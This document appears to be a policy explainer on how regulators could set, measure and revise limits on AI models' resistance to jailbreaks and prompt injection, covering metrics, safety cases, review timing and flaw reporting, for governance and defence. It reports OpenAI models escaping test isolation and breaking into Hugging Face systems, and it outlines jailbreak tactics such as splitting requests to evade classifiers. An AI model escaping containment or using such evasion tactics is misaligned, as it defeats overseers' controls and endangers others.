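| EU ban on intimate images (since December 2, 2026) | Safeguards against generating banned images | None, "reasonable and adequate" | EU legislators | Every year | Covers foreseeable circumvention |
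| China's GB/T 45654-2025 (recommended standard, in effect) | Content and refusals | 90%, 95% and 5% marks on static tests, none for injection | Issuing authorities for marks, test compilers for questions | Questions monthly, marks generally within five years | Names injection attacks |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Companies' own safety frameworks | None | Companies for frameworks, legislators for the law | Every year | Not named |
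| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect January 2027) | Companies' own safety frameworks | None | Companies for frameworks, legislators for the law | Every year | Not named |
| US testing framework (voluntary) | Government access before release | Unpublished | Federal officials | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Safety teams, auditors and internal controls | Standards due January 31, 2027 | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
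| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals (not law) | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models | None reported | Congress, and a new regulator if one passes | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

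## How could a regulator set a limit and decide when to change it?

A regulator could work out how hard a system must be to jailbreak to keep a particular harm low, then have independent testers check whether each product meets that level. It could review the limit at regular intervals, and sooner if someone finds a serious new attack. For severe misuse, cost to break is the most useful measure, but the regulator would also need to limit how long developers can take to repair flaws.

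### The harm and the attacker

A goal such as "prevent misuse" is too vague to set a numerical limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could narrow it down. Its imaginary developer considers one way of causing large-scale harm and one kind of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Testers can use this description to decide what skills, tools and budget to assume. A limit meant to stop a foreign intelligence service would have to be much stricter.

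For prompt injection, the regulator would instead list actions that an agent must never take on an attacker's behalf, such as sending money or private files.

The regulator must also decide which version of a product the limit covers. A company may offer the same model on a public website, through a programming interface and to selected researchers, with different safeguards for each. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends judging each major version's safeguards separately.

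### What to measure

| Measure | How someone could game it | How quickly a limit dates |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | Split a request across messages, files or accounts | Quickly if it depends on a known attack, slowly if it depends on how much a classifier can read |
| Attack success rate | Pick weak attacks, or train the model on the test | As soon as attackers find techniques the test lacks |
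| Cost to break | Tune safeguards to the testers' tools, or raise prices | Quickly when attack tools improve |
| Time to repair | Start the clock late, or block only the exact prompt reported | Slowly, because it doesn't depend on any one attack |

A limit on input length is the easiest to check, since an inspector only has to send a long message. But a company could comply with a badly worded cap and gain little protection. Timm and colleagues list five parts of a model's input that an attacker can manipulate: the system prompt, earlier turns, the user's main message, information about tools and their results, and follow-up messages. A cap on the main message alone would not cover the other four.

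Attack success rate is closer to what the regulator cares about, but harder to measure than it looks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain words and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. Unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three models gave fewer unsafe replies to the rewritten requests. Those models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the automated judge may have misread their replies.

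On a sample that people had also labelled, that judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have flagged safe replies less often across the whole benchmark, because measured rates were as low as 11%. Even so, it was too unreliable for a regulator to use to enforce a maximum success rate of 2%.

Maple and colleagues reduce the effect of the judge's errors by grading each model against a fixed reference model. They also keep the attacks secret so developers can't train on them. Suppose new attacks raise the reference model's unsafe rate from 10% to 20% and another model's from 8% to 16%. The other model keeps its grade because its rate is still 0.8 times the reference, even though attackers now succeed twice as often. A relative grade can therefore show which models are weakest without revealing a general decline in safety.

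Cost to break better indicates who can afford an attack. Timm and colleagues calculate it roughly as the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of techniques an attacker must try and the number of attempts needed to check each one. The result depends heavily on how the attacker tests techniques. If the attacker fully tests every technique on 103 requests, the median cost across five subjects is $925 for Grok 4.5 and about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the attacker first tries each technique on eight requests and drops those that fail on more than half, the cost falls to $164 and $393, respectively.

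Each attempt is priced at what the developer charges for using the model, so a developer that halved its prices would halve the measured cost to break it, even with the same safeguards. The figure also leaves out the attacker's labour. However, the ranking of the four models was the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried. A regulator who wants to set a minimum cost rather than rank models would have to fix the attack method and the prices, or count hours of skilled work instead of dollars.

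Time to repair covers what happens after a safeguard fails. The rule has to measure it from when someone reports a flaw, not from when the company acknowledges the report. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article on jailbreak disclosure. If the rule had measured from acknowledgement, this flaw would never have counted as late.

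For severe misuse, the best main limit is probably on the hours of skilled work needed to break a model's safeguards, with a second limit on the time needed to repair them. Attack success rates are more useful for routine checks between full tests. Whichever measure the regulator picks, it also needs a limit on false positives, because a model that refuses everything would do well on all of these measures. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a biology test that scores both how well models refuse dangerous questions and how well they answer safe ones.

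### A floor built from existing defences

A regulator could set the first limit at the level the best-protected companies already achieve. FAR.AI took this approach in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026. Under Version 1.0, no known or easily found version of a listed set of jailbreaks should reliably get working help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Timm and colleagues argue that it is hard to decide how secure a model should be, because attackers vary so much, but much easier to set a minimum. If several developers already block an attack in their products, others can be expected to block it too.

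The standard specifies the attacks a model should resist and lets developers choose how to resist them. Timm and colleagues suggest combining filters on inputs and outputs with monitors that read the model's reasoning or its internal signals, so that one can catch attacks that another misses.

This approach is practical for a regulator because the test is fairly cheap and companies can't easily argue that the requirement is impossible when their competitors meet it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could buy only AI systems that meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. According to FAR.AI, failing the test shows that a model is poorly protected.

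Common practice may be too weak for the harm in question. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, the kind that has defeated the best safeguards. If the leading companies later dropped an expensive filter, a floor defined by common practice could fall too. A regulator could prevent this by letting the floor rise as practice improves but lowering it only after publishing its reasons.

The law would also have to say who updates the standard. If the law referred to FAR.AI's latest version, a private organisation could change companies' legal duties by revising the standard. If it referred only to Version 1.0, the list of attacks would go out of date. The regulator could instead adopt each new version itself, after a short comment period.

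Some developers would find the floor much harder to reach than others. The strongest safeguards that Timm and colleagues tested took more than a year of repeated work. The team tested only models that companies run on their own servers. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't make users keep its filters switched on.

### A limit based on expected harm

Clymer and colleagues start from the harm instead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They use one to argue that an AI assistant adds no more expected harm than a set limit, which they call the threshold.

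1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know.
2. Testers try to get answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each tester completes over time.
3. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately. For example, it may tell testers when it would have banned their accounts and add the time they would need to open new ones.
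4. A mathematical model combines these times with estimates of how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed.
5. The developer subtracts the harm that people would cause without the assistant. What remains is the harm the assistant adds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 novices a year attempt some large-scale harm and each needs answers to 300 requests. Getting those answers from an unprotected assistant takes 30 days, and 20 of the novices are willing to spend that long. If 5% of those 20 succeed, the expected result is one success a year.

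Testers then find that getting 300 answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days. Only two of the 100 novices would persist for the full 90 days, so the expected number of successes falls to 0.1 a year. If novices would succeed 0.04 times a year without an AI assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.06. It would pass if the threshold were 0.1.

Suppose a new jailbreak cuts the extra time from 60 days to 10, and 12 of the 100 novices would persist for 40 days. The expected number of successes rises to 0.6 a year. The assistant accounts for 0.56 of that, far above the threshold. The method's main advantage over a bare pass mark is that the regulator can justify choosing 60 days instead of 10 and estimate how much harm a new attack could add.

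The result depends on how accurate the estimates are. If four novices rather than two would persist for 90 days, the protected assistant adds 0.16 and fails. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Developers can choose cautious estimates, but the researchers warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concerns a different use of safety cases. It describes them as a long-term aim and acknowledges the difficulty of making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

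### How long does a developer have to respond?

A regulator can use the same model to set the repair deadline. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their example, expected harm took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. The hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or, if necessary, restrict access within one month, which leaves two months to spare.

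Both numbers are illustrative, and the researchers describe the one-month promise as arbitrary. A month would be far too long if a jailbroken model could help someone cause serious harm within a few days. The researchers leave such fast-moving harms as an open problem. A regulator can't rely on repair to prevent them and would need stronger protection before release, or tighter control over who can use the model.

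Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously after release, for example through a permanent reward program, because this lets many more people look for weaknesses. If a developer tests only at intervals, it must predict how much easier attacks will become before the next test.

The starting limit needs a margin for improvements in attack tools before the next review. Suppose a regulator wants the cost to break a product to stay above $100,000 and expects better tools to halve that cost every six months. If the next review is a year away, the product has to start at $400,000. If it is four months away, about $159,000 is enough. More frequent reviews therefore allow a lower starting limit, provided they happen on time.

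### Who should test, and what should happen after a failure?

Clymer and colleagues say testers should be more skilled than the attackers they stand in for, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for getting past the safeguards. They also say testers shouldn't own shares in the company, and the developer shouldn't train its safeguards on the testers' attempts except through the same repair process it uses for everyone else. Otherwise, the product would be unusually good at stopping those particular testers.

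A regulator could employ such testers itself or approve outside organisations. SecureBio, for example, has tested several models before release and publishes the principles it follows to stay independent, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If companies could choose among approved testers, they would have a reason to pick the least demanding one. The regulator could avoid this by assigning testers and collecting the fees.

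Before anyone runs a test, the regulator should decide what happens if the system fails it. OpenAI's safety framework lists possible evidence of robustness, such as expert attacks and public jailbreak contests, but leaves the decision to an internal advisory group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this approach because it gives no proof in advance that the safeguards will be enough.

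If a product fails before release, the regulator can simply block it until it passes. After release, people depend on the product, so shutting it down for every flaw would do a lot of damage. CNAS wants the response to match the danger. For a minor jailbreak, the developer might only repair that flaw. For increasingly serious ones, it might redesign the safeguards, limit access to people who verify their identity, or end public access. The government could also protect likely targets, for example by helping to secure computer systems that a jailbroken model might help someone attack.

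Harsh penalties could discourage companies from looking for flaws. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that a record of known risks can already help people sue a developer for negligence. A regulator could reduce this problem by penalizing companies less for flaws they find and report than for flaws they ignore.

### How often should a regulator review a limit?

Reviewing a limit costs money, but leaving it unchanged lets harm grow as attackers improve. A simple model, using only invented figures, shows how to balance that cost against the harm.

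Suppose each review costs K and fully corrects the limit. Afterwards, the excess harm per month starts at zero and grows steadily at rate h. After t months it has reached ht per month, so over an interval of T months it adds up to hT²/2. Adding the cost of the review and dividing by T gives the average monthly cost:

K/T + hT/2

The first term falls as reviews become less frequent, and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

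T = √(2K/h)

If K is $2 million and h is $0.25 million per month squared, the best interval is four months. If attackers improve four times as fast, h rises to $1 million per month squared and the best interval falls to two months.

| Months between reviews | Average monthly cost, h = 0.25 | Average monthly cost, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.1 million | $2.5 million |
| 2 | $1.25 million | $2.0 million |
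| 4 | $1.0 million | $2.5 million |
| 8 | $1.25 million | $4.25 million |
| 12 | $1.7 million | $6.2 million |

The regulator doesn't need a precise estimate of h. In the slower case, reviewing every two or eight months costs only 25% more than reviewing at the best interval. In the faster case, yearly reviews, which many current rules use, cost about three times the minimum. Because of the square root, reviews need to be only twice as frequent when attacks improve four times as fast.

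### Sudden breaks and event triggers

The formula assumes harm grows steadily, but a new jailbreak can make a safeguard useless all at once. Suppose this happens once a year on average, and each break adds $3 million of harm a month until the next review. Between reviews, monthly harm would then rise by a long-run average of $0.25 million each month ($3 million divided by 12). This is the same rate as in the slower case above, so the formula still gives an interval of four months.

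A single break can be much worse than that average. One that comes halfway between reviews costs $6 million, and one that comes just after a review costs $12 million. If the break triggers a review and the developer repairs the flaw within a week, the harm is about $0.7 million. Even with another $2 million for the extra review, the total is less than half the $6 million cost of waiting two months. Reviewing every month instead would reduce the harm from a typical break to $1.5 million, but the regulator would have to pay for 12 reviews a year.

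Companies already respond to events. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 after a security breach. During internal tests, OpenAI's models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The breach wasn't a prompt-based attack, but a regulator could use the same kind of trigger for revising a limit. It would have to define the events in advance, or companies and officials would argue about whether each new jailbreak counted.

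CNAS's proposals would supply much of the necessary evidence. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) meet monthly with developers to discuss the balance between attack and defence. These meetings would cost far less than a full review, and the regulator could use them to update its estimate of h and schedule the next review sooner or later.

The two agencies would also run a single process for new jailbreaks. They would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, tell the rest of the government and decide when the public could safely learn about it. CNAS would have them judge the danger on four axes:

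- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one subject or many subjects.
- Depth is whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent carries out.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or repeat the technique.

These axes overlap with the industry's severity scales, but CNAS would have government agencies do the grading instead of the developers. CNAS doesn't propose scores or cut-offs, so a regulator would still have to decide which combinations trigger a review. The regulator could reasonably review the limit whenever a jailbreak enables severe harm that was otherwise out of reach, even if only one team knows the technique. Waiting for the technique to spread would make the review too late.

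### Getting flaws reported

An event trigger works only if somebody reports the event. Gleave and Barton-Cooper found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google relied on feedback buttons in its products, which don't let users describe a technique and don't confirm that anyone has read the report.

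Even companies that offer rewards usually require researchers to sign agreements not to discuss their findings, and these sometimes still apply after the flaw is fixed. A researcher who finds that one jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the others. Anthropic's reporting program for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 is an exception. It requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish after coordinating the timing with the company.

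Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. The form would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policy it violates. Where possible, it would also give how often the flaw appears, which would help a regulator tell a rare mistake from a reliable jailbreak. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules, and a central body would send each report to every company affected.

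Gleave and Barton-Cooper also want an independent body to receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them and set a limited period of secrecy while developers make repairs. The body would then publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took. Regulators could use those figures to enforce a limit on repair time.

The model for this independent body is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers' cooperation. Researchers may trust an independent body more than CNAS's proposed government process, partly because the NSA is an intelligence agency with its own interest in hacking techniques. But an independent body could not order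 repairs, so it would need a duty to pass serious cases to the regulator.

### Designing an input cap

A regulator could apply all these steps to an input cap, which suits products with a narrow purpose. In this invented example, it sets rules for banks' customer service chatbots. It wants to prevent customers from getting help to commit fraud, or getting other customers' details, by sending more text than the bank's classifier can check. The measure is the number of tokens in the whole conversation.

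The classifier can process 8,000 tokens. The bank's instructions take up 1,500, and the bank reserves another 1,500 for the next reply. That leaves 5,000 for everything else, including earlier turns, files and information the chatbot looks up. The regulator sets the cap slightly lower, at 4,500 tokens (about seven pages), because different systems divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

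| Part of the rule | Invented requirement |
|---|---|
| Initial value | 4,500 tokens, not counting the bank's instructions and the next reply |
| Limit on attempts | The bank checks an account after ten blocked requests in a day |
| Exemption | Signed-in customers may send longer documents if a larger classifier reads them in full |
| Retests | Every four months, and before the bank changes the model or classifier |
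| Triggers | Someone confirms a serious jailbreak below the cap, or retests find a success rate above 1% |
| Emergency change | The regulator may lower the cap to 2,000 tokens for up to 30 days |
| Expiry | The cap ends after two years unless the regulator renews it with new evidence |
| Loosening | The bank passes two retests in a row at the higher length without more false positives |

The exemption lets a customer submit a long complaint, but it also gives an attacker a way around the cap. The regulator could require the bank to process these documents with a separate model that has no access to accounts. This applies the recommendation in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* to add oversight wherever a developer relaxes a model's restrictions for trusted users.

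Testers should try several lengths, such as 300, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,500 tokens, and adapt their attacks to the classifier. They should also test before each change of model, because a new model might be able to follow disguised requests that the old classifier can't recognise.

Suppose that in the sixth month a researcher reports a technique that succeeds 6% of the time at 4,000 tokens but almost never below 2,000. The regulator lowers the cap to 2,000 that day, and the bank retrains its classifier. Two weeks later, testers find a success rate of 0.5% at 4,500 tokens, so the regulator restores the old cap. The 30-day limit stops an emergency measure from becoming permanent without a proper review.

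If the technique had worked just as well at 300 tokens, lowering the cap would have inconvenienced customers without stopping the attack. The bank would have had to repair the classifier or, until it had done so, switch off the part of the chatbot that could cause harm. The emergency power therefore needs to cover these measures as well as the cap.

An expiry date pushes a regulator to hold a review it might otherwise never hold, but customers could lose protection if the regulator missed the deadline. The rule could let a bank drop the cap after two years only if the bank shows that other safeguards pass the same tests.

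The loosening conditions keep the cap from staying in place after it is no longer needed. If the bank installs a classifier that can read 32,000 tokens, the original reason for the 4,500-token cap no longer applies. The bank could then apply for a higher cap, say 12,000 tokens, and offer it to a small share of customers first. If testers found that attacks succeeded more often at the new length, the cap would stay at 4,500 tokens, even though the classifier could read every word.
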